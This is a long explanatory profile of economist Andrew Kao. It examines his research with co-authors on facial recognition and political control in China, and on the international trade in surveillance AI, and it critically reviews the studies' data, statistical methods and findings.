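# Andrew Kao: Economist of AI, Autocracy and Misuse

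## Education, research training and posts, 2016 to 2026

Andrew Kao is a doctoral student in economics at Harvard University. He works in political economy, the study of how political power and economic activity affect each other, and most of his research is about new technology. His best-known paper, "AI-tocracy" (2023), written with the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines how facial recognition serves political control in China. The four have since studied the worldwide trade in surveillance AI, which includes facial recognition and related software that can identify and track people. With another team that includes Fred Heiding and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, Kao has tested how well language models automate spear phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages tailored to one recipient.

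Every paper on his list has at least one co-author, and some have nothing to do with AI. With Sara Ji, for instance, he has estimated how much the personal staff of US representatives contribute to lawmaking, using staffers' moves between offices. Kao reports on his website that staffers account for at least 40 per cent of the gap in bills written between high- and low-performing offices.

### Chicago

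According to his CV, Kao earned a BS in computational and applied mathematics and a BA in economics with honours from the University of Chicago, where he studied from 2016 to 2020. He interned at two investment firms in 2017 and was a research assistant to the economist Leonardo Bursztyn from 2018 to 2020. From 2020 to 2022 he worked for Yang as a predoctoral fellow, which in economics means a full-time research assistant to a professor, usually in the years before a doctorate. Over the same period he held a research fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School's Evidence for Policy Design programme. He began his doctorate at Harvard in 2022.

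His student activities suggest an early interest in large-scale risk. He was co-president of UChicago Effective Altruists from 2017 to 2020. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members give high priority to the dangers of advanced AI. In 2018 and 2019 he also led an "existential risk cohort" at Oeconomica, an undergraduate research organisation. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. It is unclear from his CV which of these the cohort covered. In 2023, by then at Harvard, he held an Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. Global priorities research is the study of which of the world's problems most deserve scarce resources. Kao also lists two talks from that year on an older CV,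 one at the fellowship's closing conference and one to a China Global Priorities Group.

The later papers on surveillance and phishing may have grown out of these concerns, but Kao gives no reason for his choice of subject on his website or on either CV. The project that brought him to Chinese AI also belonged to Yang and two co-authors before he had any part in it.

### The China AI project

Those three economists specialize in different areas. Beraja, who works on technological innovation and business cycles, moved from MIT to the Haas School of Business at Berkeley in 2025. Yang holds a chair in economics at Harvard and, according to the Salata Institute's *David Yang*, studies what keeps authoritarian regimes stable and what changes them, mainly in historical and present-day China. Yuchtman, a political economist, was at the London School of Economics when the three began publishing on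 AI.

Kao's name first appears in the acknowledgements of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020), *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. In a September 2020 draft, they thank him and three others for "extraordinary research assistance", and then thank seven more assistants. They do not specify which part of the work he did. They had first circulated the study that August, so Kao must have joined the work within months of leaving Chicago, if not sooner. By 2021 he was a co-author of theirs, on a column titled "Autocratic AI dystopias" for the economics site VoxEU. "AI-tocracy" followed two years later.

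In the 2020 study's account, a police force that buys facial recognition software usually has to give the supplier data to run it on, such as street-camera video and perhaps a database of names and faces. The supplier trains its algorithms on that data. A trained algorithm can be used in more than one product at once, unlike an engineer's time, so the firm can build a product for shops from the same code. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, Yang says that a shop trying to tell first-time visitors from regulars faces much the same technical problem as a police department looking for a face.

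The effect could also have gone the other way, because a firm with a large police contract has to put engineers on it, and its commercial products might suffer. In the published version, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the firms' names. They found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one contract. To measure output, they used the official register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades, and they trained a neural network to sort the entries into commercial, government and general-purpose products.

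They then compared two groups of firms that had public security contracts, meaning contracts with the police or another domestic security agency. Firms in the first group had won their first such contract in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) with more surveillance cameras per head than the median. The authors call these contracts data-rich. Firms in the second group had won theirs in prefectures below the median. Both groups had a security agency as a client, so the prestige, money and connections that come with such a client should largely cancel out, leaving the difference in data.

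Three years after the contracts, the firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2 per cent over the pre-contract level. They had also released 2.9 more government products, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work. Before the contracts, product releases in the two groups had followed similar trends.

The published standard error puts the plausible range for the figure of 1.9 at roughly 0.8 to 2.9. The gap was about one product after a year, half that at eighteen months, and clearly and steadily different from zero only in the third year. The neural network agreed with human coders on a product's intended customer in 72 per cent of test cases, which is good but leaves room for error, although the researchers set it to use the label "commercial" sparingly. They also could not observe the transfer of data,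 so they inferred access from the number of cameras nearby.

Another concern is that better firms win better contracts. The firms with data-rich contracts were indeed older and had more capital. To address this, Beraja and colleagues control for each firm's earlier output and funding, exclude Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, and look separately at firms that won contracts outside their home province. The result holds each time. These checks are not as strong as assigning contracts at random, but together they make the rival explanation less plausible. The shared-algorithm explanation is somewhat less secure than the effect itself, and Yang, speaking to Harvard Magazine, called it "our speculation".

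The 2020 draft included a model of the whole economy that the published article leaves out. In the model, giving firms more government data could speed up growth, but it left citizens better off only if the sharing across products was strong enough to make up for the resources drawn into innovation. In the published article, the authors decline to judge whether the commercial gains justify the harm to privacy and civil liberties. They end by asking whether surveillance states might have a lasting advantage in AI, and what that would imply for trade. Much of Kao's later work with them addresses one of these two questions.

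### Harvard

Kao's doctoral funding began with the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, which he lists for 2021 and 2022. Harvard's Center for American Political Studies made him an affiliate and gave him a seed grant in 2023. He has been a doctoral affiliate of the university's Center for International Development since 2024, and he has received support from smaller research funds at Harvard in each year from 2024 to 2026.

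In 2025, Kao received the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, the award closest to his subject, in its first year. The payments company Stripe planned a first cohort of 15 to 20 graduate students and early-career researchers because the economics of AI "remains surprisingly understudied", according to the announcement carried by Marginal Revolution, *Stripe economics of AI fellowship* (2025). The fellowship offered a baseline grant of $10,000, a conference in San Francisco and possible access to data from Stripe and its customers, according to a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship*. Applicants did not need to have a project already. Kao does not link the grant to any particular study on his CV.

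He also regularly reviews other people's research. His older CV lists two journals for which he had refereed, or advised the editors on whether to publish a paper. The newer one lists eight, including the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Since 2024 he has been a field specialist in innovation and meta-science (research on research itself) for the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions expert evaluations of papers and publishes the evaluations openly. At Harvard he has taught in courses on the political economy of democracies and non-democracies, and since 2025 he has organised a reading group on geoeconomics, the use of economic ties for geopolitical ends.

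As of December 2026, Kao is in the fifth year of his doctorate. Harvard's directory entry, *Andrew Kao*, lists him as a PhD candidate in economics. Economists about to graduate normally apply for academic posts in the autumn and present one study, the job market paper, as their main credential. Kao names no such paper on his website or CV, and no public listing shows him as a candidate this season. This is decent evidence that he is not on the market, though personal pages are often out of date.

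### Four statistical tools

The studies in the following sections rely on a few methods that one example can explain. Suppose a chain of cafés wants to know whether outdoor tables raise sales.

The café by the railway station outsells the one in the side street every month, with or without tables, and every café is busy in December. *Fixed effects* are controls that remove both kinds of difference. In effect, the analyst checks whether cafés with tables sell more than their own usual sales and the chain's usual sales for that month would predict. Fixed effects don't remove a change that affects only one café at one time. If a new manager brings in tables and better coffee in the same week, fixed effects cannot separate the effect of the tables from that of the coffee.

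An *event study* lines the cafés up by the month in which each got its tables and follows sales month by month on either side. A jump that begins with the tables is encouraging. If sales were already climbing beforehand, something else was probably at work. Beraja and colleagues combined the two methods, and in words their equation runs:

commercial products of a firm to date = firm effect + period effect + effect of time since the first contract + extra effect if that contract was data-rich + error

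The 1.9 products are the "extra effect" three years on.

But managers may put out more tables when they expect more customers. The comparison is then misleading, because sales might have been higher anyway. An *instrumental variable* is an outside source of variation that avoids this problem. Suppose the furniture supplier's van broke down, and half the cafés got their tables late for reasons unrelated to their business. If the cafés that got their tables on time had four more tables on average and sold 40 more cups a day, each table added about ten cups a day. This reasoning holds only if the breakdown affected sales solely through the tables. Sunshine would be a poor instrument because it leads managers to put out more tables but also brings in customers directly.

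A *standard deviation* measures how widely a quantity varies around its average. If a café sells 200 cups on an average day with a standard deviation of 30, and sales follow a bell curve, it will sell between 170 and 230 cups on about two days in three. A gain of 15 cups is half a standard deviation, which lets an analyst compare it with a change in something measured in different units, such as staff turnover. An effect can look larger or smaller depending on the scale used. In the study by Beraja and colleagues, firms with public security contracts had released an average of 9.4 commercial products before their first contract, with a standard deviation of 17.9 because a few firms had released a great many. An extra 1.9 products is a fifth of the average but only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

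## AI and political control in China, 2021 to 2023

Economists have long held that autocracy is bad for invention. A ruling group has reason to resist growth and new technology, which can erode its profits and power, and entrepreneurs have less reason to build something valuable if the state may seize it. If an autocracy does grow, the conventional view is that people will ask for more liberal institutions as their incomes rise, as Beraja explained in Laursen, *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*.

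In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue that facial recognition in China departs from this pattern in two ways. AI is a technology of prediction, and a government that wants to stay in power has much to gain from predicting who will protest and finding them afterwards. When it buys tools for this, it also pays the suppliers and gives them data, which the earlier study had linked to more commercial products. These purchases would then both strengthen the regime and improve AI. The earlier study had not established whether police contracts helped the government keep control, or whether contracts signed for that purpose still led to commercial products.

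Beraja, Kao and colleagues called the relationship between AI and autocracy a symbiosis in an August 2021 draft of *AI-tocracy*, and "mutually reinforcing" in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They see something similar in Soviet aerospace and in the chemical industry of imperial Germany, and they accept that democracies can also sponsor invention, as the United States did through its military research agency DARPA. In their view, AI supplies part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, and repression is one of several things that have helped the country's AI industry. They do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They add that the cycle is not inevitable, because the fear of expropriation and other drawbacks of autocracy could outweigh it.

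### The data

The measure of unrest comes from the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), which uses software to extract events from news articles around the world. Beraja and colleagues found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, counting protests, demands (for aid or a change of leader, for example) and threats (such as a threat to boycott). Protests make up only about a quarter of the average count and threats nearly half, so the measure covers much more than street protests.

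The data on purchases and products came from the earlier study's records of 2,997,105 government contracts and 7,837 facial recognition firms. Public security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these firms, and other public bodies, such as state banks, hospitals and schools, had signed 6,557. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial or central authorities. This exclusion affects Xinjiang most, where surveillance is especially heavy and the provincial government issued almost 40 per cent of the public security AI contracts.

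Because the Chinese state controls the press, a count based on news reports may miss a lot of unrest. The authors reply that, according to earlier research, censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the central government may even welcome such reports because they reveal what local officials would rather hide. They also compared their counts with others drawn from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the United States, and found very similar levels. Their main tests gave similar results when run separately for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity and so probably in how heavily the state censors them.

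These answers are good for the first of the three tests below but less complete for the second, on whether AI reduces unrest. If police forces with better technology also became better at keeping incidents out of the news, the data would understate unrest.

### Unrest and police purchases

The first test is whether police buy more AI after unrest. The authors allow a quarter of a year for the paperwork, and in words their equation runs:

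police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local conditions + error

The local conditions are economic output, population, government revenue and the AI that the police already own. β is about 0.20 whichever of these are included. When unrest in a prefecture rises by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rise by about a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter.

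However, one standard deviation of unrest in the article is 18.5 events, far above the average of 2.4, because a few prefectures have very many events. The estimate therefore describes a serious outbreak and is of little use for judging the effect of a single demonstration. The raw counts also need some care, because an average of 2.4 events over the sample's 8,167 prefecture-quarters comes to nearly 20,000 events, about twice the total given in the article, which does not explain the difference.

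The timing supports their reading. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual just before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back. But a third factor, such as a wave of factory closures, could still have caused both the unrest and the spending. To deal with this, they used the weather as an instrumental variable. A storm, for example, can affect unrest by causing hardship, keeping people at home or making it harder to deploy police. They started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and combined them with each other and with an indicator of whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure that drops predictors that add little. This left them less room to pick the predictors that gave the answer they wanted.

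With this instrument, the estimate rises to between 0.35 and 0.38. Weather could also affect police budgets through the local economy, but controlling for output and government revenue makes little difference. The procedure also divides the data at random, and the estimate depends on the division. The published figures all come from a single random seed, the number that fixes how the computer makes the division. When Beraja and colleagues tried 100 seeds, the median estimate was 0.241, so the headline figures are on the high side. The median is fairly close to the 0.20 from the simpler method, which makes the basic finding more believable, though the effect looks smaller.

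Local officials might also buy AI just to persuade their superiors that they are doing something. The authors call this "window dressing" and give two reasons to doubt it. First, police also bought more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest, by about 0.42 to 0.44 of a standard deviation. Second, a year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers and putting a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted the software only for display.

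### Police AI and later unrest

Whether the technology works is harder to establish. Police buy AI where there has been unrest, and unrest in one quarter tends to be followed by more in the next, so a simple comparison could make AI look as though it caused protests. The authors instead ask whether prefectures that already own more police AI react less to weather that usually brings unrest:

unrest = a × AI already bought + b × unrest-prone weather + c × (weather × AI already bought) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + error

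"Unrest-prone weather" is the amount of unrest that the LASSO procedure predicts from the weather and from events elsewhere. The important term is c, because a negative c means that AI weakens the link between weather and unrest.

In the baseline estimate, b is 0.9176 and c is −0.2265. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest-prone weather goes with a rise in unrest of about 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the rise in unrest is about 0.69 standard deviations, so the extra AI removes about a quarter of the effect.

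The table shows this result alongside variations in which Beraja and colleagues replaced police AI with something else. All the figures are theirs except the last column, which is the third column divided by the second.

| Measured before the weather arrives | Effect of weather (b) | Change per extra standard deviation (c) | Significance of c | Share of effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI, baseline | 0.918 | −0.227 | 10% level | 25% |
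| Police AI, all controls | 0.951 | −0.266 | 5% level | 28% |
| Police AI combined with cameras | 0.911 | −0.569 | 5% level | 62% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.938 | −0.044 | not significant | 5% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.977 | −0.011 | not significant | 1% |

Significance at the 10 per cent level means that, if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero less than one time in ten. Economists usually prefer the 5 per cent level, or one in twenty. The baseline estimate narrowly misses that level, but meets it with controls for population or for all the local conditions together. This is decent evidence, but it is statistically the weakest step in the paper's argument.

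Cameras alone did not reduce the influence of the weather, but they appear to more than double the effect of AI when the two are combined. The paper reports that the combination cuts the weather's influence in half, though its coefficients imply a reduction of a little over 60 per cent. These results fit the idea that the software needs good video, and that video is of limited use to the police without software to search it.

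The main weakness is that AI was not assigned to prefectures at random. Places that buy a lot of it may be richer, better run or more repressive in other ways. The paper therefore looks at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security. If good local government or a taste for new technology explained the result, that AI should also have gone with less unrest, but its estimated effect is much smaller and not significant. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion make no noticeable difference, and controlling for police hiring leaves the result almost unchanged.

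These checks help but are not conclusive. The margin of error around the police estimate runs from about −0.45 to just below zero, so it includes the −0.044 for other public bodies. The two kinds of AI probably differ in their effect, but the data do not firmly establish this. A prefecture could also have recruited informers or made more arrests when it bought AI, and the data include no direct measure of either.

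In average weather, extra police AI made almost no difference to the amount of unrest (the baseline estimate of a is −0.008). But when the weather favoured unrest, prefectures with a lot of police AI had fewer events than those with little. This is evidence that AI reduces unrest in those conditions, but it does not show that buying AI makes a place much quieter from one year to the next.

### Police contracts and new software

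The third test is about the suppliers. Kao and his coauthors call a public security contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the quarter before the contract. They acknowledge that this is a proxy, since they cannot observe why an agency signed. They follow each firm's software releases before and after its first such contract.

Two years after the contract, firms had released about 10.7 more products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About 5.1 were commercial, 3.5 were for government, and the rest were general-purpose. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford brief on the 2021 working paper, gives somewhat lower estimates of about four commercial products and three for government. In the published version, the plausible range for commercial products is wide, from about 0.4 to 9.8. The firms had not been on a different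 path before their contracts, and defining political motivation by the unrest that the weather predicts gives similar results.

To test whether any government contract in a tense prefecture would have had the same effect, by bringing the firm prestige or connections, Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others that had won contracts from non-police bodies in equally tense places. The police suppliers still released 9.8 more products, 5.5 of them commercial. But when they controlled for firm size and contract value, the gaps shrank to 4.0 and 2.0, and neither was statistically significant. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, with the same controls, the gaps were 4.1 and 1.6, and both were significant.

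The authors consider these controls too strict, because money is one way a contract helps a firm. That is a fair objection to controlling for the contract's value, but a less persuasive one to controlling for the firm's size before the contract, which could well explain later growth. The commercial benefit looks real, but it may be closer to two products than to five.

The suppliers were also more likely to start selling AI abroad after a politically motivated contract than after a non-police contract in a similar place, by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The authors describe this increase as a tripling, and treat exports as a sign that the products are internationally competitive. But exporting was rare. They found 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms, and about 1 per cent of the firms with a politically motivated contract had exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

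Politically motivated contracts, signed after unrest, led firms to produce at least as much commercial software as police contracts signed in calmer periods. Firms that had never won a contract might have lost staff or investors to those that had, but the paper found no harm to them and reports some signs of a benefit.

The largest of these signs is hard to interpret. Firms without contracts released about 24 more products in the two years after unrest in their home prefecture, more than twice the gain among contract winners. Contracts won by other firms seem unlikely to have had such an effect. More probably, places with unrest also had software industries that were growing fast for other reasons. Among firms based in the same prefecture as a contract winner, the effect was close to zero. That is still good evidence against serious harm to neighbouring firms, though the study covers only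 facial recognition and cannot show whether other kinds of AI lost out.

### Reception

Soon after the working paper came out, the team presented its argument to a wider audience in a VoxEU column, *Autocratic AI dystopias*, subtitled "From science fiction to social science fact" (Yuchtman, Kao and colleagues, 2021). A column with the same title followed on the development site VoxDev in 2023, according to Kao. Yuchtman also discussed the research on VoxEU's podcast *AI*. According to the podcast's summary, China's orders for facial recognition pay for innovation at home, and what is good for entrepreneurs may be bad for protest.

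When the article appeared in the journal, Avi Goldfarb, an economist of AI at the University of Toronto who was not involved in it, called it "pioneering research in AI and political economy" in Dizikes (2023), *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*. Beraja told Dizikes that the findings do not contradict the large body of research in which democracies grow faster, but identify one way an autocracy can grow more than it otherwise would. Yuchtman was even more cautious with Laursen, pointing out that inventive people may leave an autocracy, that foreign investors may stay away, and that an economy devoted to tools of repression may neglect other technologies. He also thought it unclear how far progress in facial recognition carries over to other kinds of AI, such as the vision systems of self-driving cars.

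Eddie Yang, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, made a competing argument. He is not the Yang of the "AI-tocracy" team. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces part of his abstract. He argued that people living under repression hide what they think, so their data is less informative and AI trained on it performs worse. Using an experiment and data on Chinese censorship, he found that AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased, and that the drop was larger in a crisis. More data did not easily solve the problem, although material from freer countries helped.

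*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, a 2023 Crooked Timber post by political scientists, cited this as evidence for their earlier suggestion in *Foreign Affairs* that biased algorithms do more damage in autocracies, where few people can openly point out the errors.

Eddie Yang's result concerns text and may apply less to facial recognition, because a camera can record people's faces even if they are afraid to speak. His argument applies more strongly to software that tries to predict who will protest, because such predictions depend on opinions and plans that people have good reason to hide. The two studies can both be right if AI helps the police find people but is much worse at inferring what those people think.

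Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) have since questioned the common assumption that AI favours autocracies, in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, concentrates on mistakes. When a system flags innocent people, it creates grievances and teaches them that obedience will not keep them safe. When it misses real opponents, the regime may feel secure while they organise out of sight. Missed opponents are a particular difficulty for "AI-tocracy", because GDELT records only what reaches the news. Unrest would appear to fall whether the opposition had given up or gone underground. The data for "AI-tocracy" are in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can rerun the tests or try a different measure of unrest.

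## The global trade in surveillance AI, 2022 to 2026

In "AI-tocracy", Kao and his co-authors found that Chinese facial recognition firms became more likely to export after winning police contracts in places with unrest. The next question was who their foreign customers were. If many were governments facing protests, technology that China developed partly for political control could be serving the same purpose elsewhere.

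Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) proposed two hypotheses in *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, a short summary for the Brookings Institution. They expected the Chinese government's demand for facial recognition to make its suppliers more competitive abroad, and those suppliers to sell disproportionately to regimes with similar political aims. Brookings published their full working paper, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, in January 2023. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued its own version (2023) later that year, with a warning in the abstract that China's exports could "enhance and beget more autocracies abroad".

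The fullest version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues' April 2025 draft, omits that warning from the abstract but has a similar sentence in the introduction. Its main estimates are the same as in their July 2023 draft, but it has more checks and a more cautious account of the trade's political effects.

In May 2026 Kao still listed the study on his website as a working paper, with an invitation to revise and resubmit it to the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. The journal had not accepted the paper, and its numbers could still change.

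### Counting the deals

Customs statistics have no product code for AI, so the team built its own record. They began with the bibliography of *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A program collected the text of the 1,300 sources, and language-processing software identified the exporting and importing countries, the company and the year. Research assistants then checked the entries by hand. Only 313 of the sources described a trade deal.

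The team also searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the Carnegie report, which added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. The report aimed to draw attention to surveillance states, so its selection of firms might have been slanted. To correct for this, the team ran the same search on 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a commercial database. The final count was 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

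The main counts cover the 100 largest economies, which account for 1,488 of the deals. China exported 238 times, to 83 countries, and the United States 211 times, to 57 countries. Other exporters made about 70 per cent of the recorded deals.

To find out how many deals the software had missed, the team used Google as a test case and read all 206 sources that the software had rejected. Two described real deals. That is a good result, though the test covers only deals that somebody wrote about, and the press follows Google more closely than it follows most surveillance firms.

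The category is also broad. It includes a "Safe City" system that Huawei sold to Laos, security equipment from the German company Bosch for a bridge in China, and Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. The authors include sales to private companies because many of these are subcontracts for a government. As a check, they repeat most tests using only "smart city" deals, which are for urban surveillance systems, and usually get similar results. They know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals. Among these, the median is close to $22 million for both Chinese and other exporters.

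### China's advantage

China exports a lot of everything, so a large number of AI deals is not in itself a sign of special strength. Economists say that a country has a comparative advantage in a product when it does better there than its trade in other products would suggest. For this comparison, Beraja and colleagues used United Nations data on 16 categories of goods that they associate with frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries and each technology, they recorded whether any trade took place. Written out, the comparison is:

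trade (yes or no) = β1 × exporter is China + β2 × product is surveillance AI + β3 × both + size of the two economies + distance + error

The important term, β3, is 0.474, with a standard error of 0.030. (A standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is, and the true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.) The authors describe this as a 47-point gap between China's exports of AI and its exports of other frontier technologies. More exactly, the gap between AI exports and other frontier technology exports is 47 percentage points more favourable for China than for the rest of the world.

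However, only 33 countries in the sample exported any surveillance AI, so much of the rest of the world is weak competition. China's advantage over the United States alone is about 17 points, which is still well outside the margin of error and is probably the more informative figure.

The other goods, which include steam turbines and radioactive materials, are an imperfect comparison. An AI deal enters the data only if someone publicises it, whereas customs officers record ordinary shipments regardless. The authors therefore rely mainly on whether two countries trade at all, which should be easier to compare than the amount. They find the same pattern when they use the amount.

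Kao and his coauthors suggest that China leads mainly because of industrial policy, including subsidies and tax breaks for AI firms, and demand from the Chinese police. Trade economists call the second a home-market effect, in which firms that serve a large demand at home become strong exporters. The trade study does not measure how much either reason matters, and the best evidence for the role of the police is still the team's earlier work inside China.

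### The buyers

Mature democracies in the sample had imported surveillance AI 18.2 times on average, compared with 8.5 times for autocracies and weak democracies, which score below 7 on the Polity scale of political institutions. But autocracies and weak democracies also import less frontier technology in general. After adjusting for this and for the size of each economy, they are 3.3 points more likely to import surveillance AI than expected from their other purchases. This roughly offsets their general shortfall of 3.8 points, so they are about as likely to buy surveillance AI as mature democracies with economies of similar size.

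Compared with its other frontier exports, China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 42. The estimate for the United States is −1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the July 2023 draft, Beraja and colleagues put the share of deals going to autocracies and weak democracies at 44 per cent for China and 24 per cent for the United States. However, the averages in the same draft's summary table imply about 60 per cent for China.

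China seems to sell its other frontier goods to almost every country, so a yes-or-no measure of trade could hardly reveal a political lean in them. But when the authors use the amount of trade instead, they still find a strong lean in AI and little or none in the other goods. They also find no sign that countries receiving more Chinese aid buy more Chinese surveillance AI.

Income is harder to rule out as an explanation. The paper repeats its test with 167 other national characteristics in place of the political regime. Countries with above-median income per head were 24 points less likely to import surveillance AI from China, relative to other technologies, so income makes about as much difference as the regime does. The main regressions control for the total size of an importer's economy but not for income per head. Autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer, so some of China's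 apparent lean toward them could reflect demand for cheaper equipment. The paper mentions price as a possible reason for buying from China.

American firms might also keep quiet about sales to repressive governments, which would make US exports look more democratic than they are. Beraja and colleagues reply that firms do announce such sales, and they reproduce an American company's press release about a deal with Kuwait. When they also drop the United States from their comparisons between China and the rest of the world, China's advantage rises slightly, from 47 to 49 points. This answers the objection well for China's overall advantage, but not for the contrast between China's lean and America's, which depends on the deals that may be missing.

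Three of the 23 American firms in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, have publicly announced restrictions on sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018. In a check limited to deals made before that year, China's lean falls to 17 points and is significant only at the 10 per cent level, while American exports lean towards mature democracies by 23 points, so company bans did not create the contrast. However, the estimates for China in this check need correcting or explaining, because they are identical, digit for digit, to those in another check that is supposed to use only the deals from the Carnegie sources.

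### Purchases in years of unrest

To test whether governments buy this technology for political control, the team examined whether imports rose in years with more unrest, using country and year fixed effects. The unrest data again come from GDELT and cover 18.4 million events worldwide. The definition of unrest is wider than in "AI-tocracy" and includes sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval.

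The table shows the change in surveillance AI imports associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in the same year. Standard errors are in brackets. The estimates control for each country's time trend, total trade and GDP.

| Importers and exporter | No controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from China | 0.073 (0.041) | 0.097 (0.048) |
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from the US | 0.110 (0.152) | 0.236 (0.139) |
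| Mature democracies, from China | −0.055 (0.049) | −0.071 (0.053) |

In autocracies and weak democracies, a serious rise in unrest is associated with a 7 percentage point higher chance of a deal with China that year, or nearly 10 points with controls. The smaller estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the larger one is just significant at the 5 per cent level.

The authors found no increase in purchases two years before unrest, and take this as a sign that unrest causes the imports. This evidence is thin because they use the year just before the unrest as the baseline, which leaves only one earlier year to check. Annual data also cannot show whether a deal came before or after that year's protests, and governments may take many months to negotiate a large surveillance system. In the year after unrest, imports dip by about a third of the earlier rise, so some governments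 may just have bought sooner than they otherwise would have.

The difference between regimes is better supported. Autocracies and weak democracies differ from mature democracies by about 0.13 without controls and 0.17 with them, and each gap is at least twice its approximate standard error. The evidence for a difference between exporters is very weak. The team concludes that countries with unrest want Chinese AI in particular, but the American estimates are larger than the Chinese ones and far less precise, so the data are compatible with these governments buying more from anyone who will sell to them.

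Imports of Chinese weapons also rise in years of unrest, but Chinese investment in construction does not. This suggests that the governments were looking for means of control, not just doing more business with China.

Another of Kao's papers makes it less likely that economic slumps explain both unrest and changes in what a country buys. "Protests", by Davide Cantoni, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2024), describes 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020. According to Kao's summary, protest was not strongly related to a country's economic performance from year to year, but people's values helped predict who took part. In autocracies and weak democracies, the trend in protests changed during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, and protest movements became more important afterwards. Movements tended to spread from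 place to place, peak and then fade. The four also found that the United States, China and Russia were the countries most over-represented in research.

### Exporting a surveillance state

To see whether buying surveillance AI during unrest changes a country's politics, the team used a database of elections called NELDA. They combined 27 of its questions, such as whether the government harassed the opposition and whether foreign monitors were present, into an index of election quality. They then compared the index's values in 2005 to 2007 with those at the end of the 2010s.

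Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections got worse in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in imports was associated with a fall of 0.556 on the index (standard error 0.209), which is large because the index has a standard deviation of about 0.6 among these countries.

In the 2025 draft, Beraja and colleagues write that the imports and the decline "may be joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", and they do not present the decline as an effect of the technology. A ruler who feels threatened might buy cameras, harass opponents and keep out election monitors, without the cameras causing the rest. The July 2023 draft does not include this caveat. Kao's three co-authors had already made the point in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, a commentary service. The reprint in the Taipei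 Times (2024) credits Kao only with a contribution. A one-line summary on Project Syndicate's author page, *David Y. Yang*, goes further than the article, stating that the three conclude that China's exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

There are also reasons to doubt how much the index shows. The strongest association is with the part of the index that covers peaceful elections, which counts riots and protests after the vote. The measure of imports includes only deals from years of high unrest, so unrest affects both measures. Most of the association remains after controlling for a country's total unrest, but the control may not remove the problem entirely. The part on fair elections shows no clear change in the long-run comparison, though it declines in a separate year-by-year analysis. For smart city deals, in which a government is explicitly the buyer, the long-run association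 with the whole index is −0.206 and not statistically significant.

American surveillance AI is associated with a similar decline in election quality, of 0.671 on the index, although this estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 0.360. In mature democracies, imports from China are not associated with any consistent change. The pattern seems to depend more on the buyer's type of government than on the seller's country, which supports the joint-outcome reading and fits poorly with the paper's title. China appears to sell more readily to these governments, but the study gives no reason to think that Chinese software damages elections more than American software.

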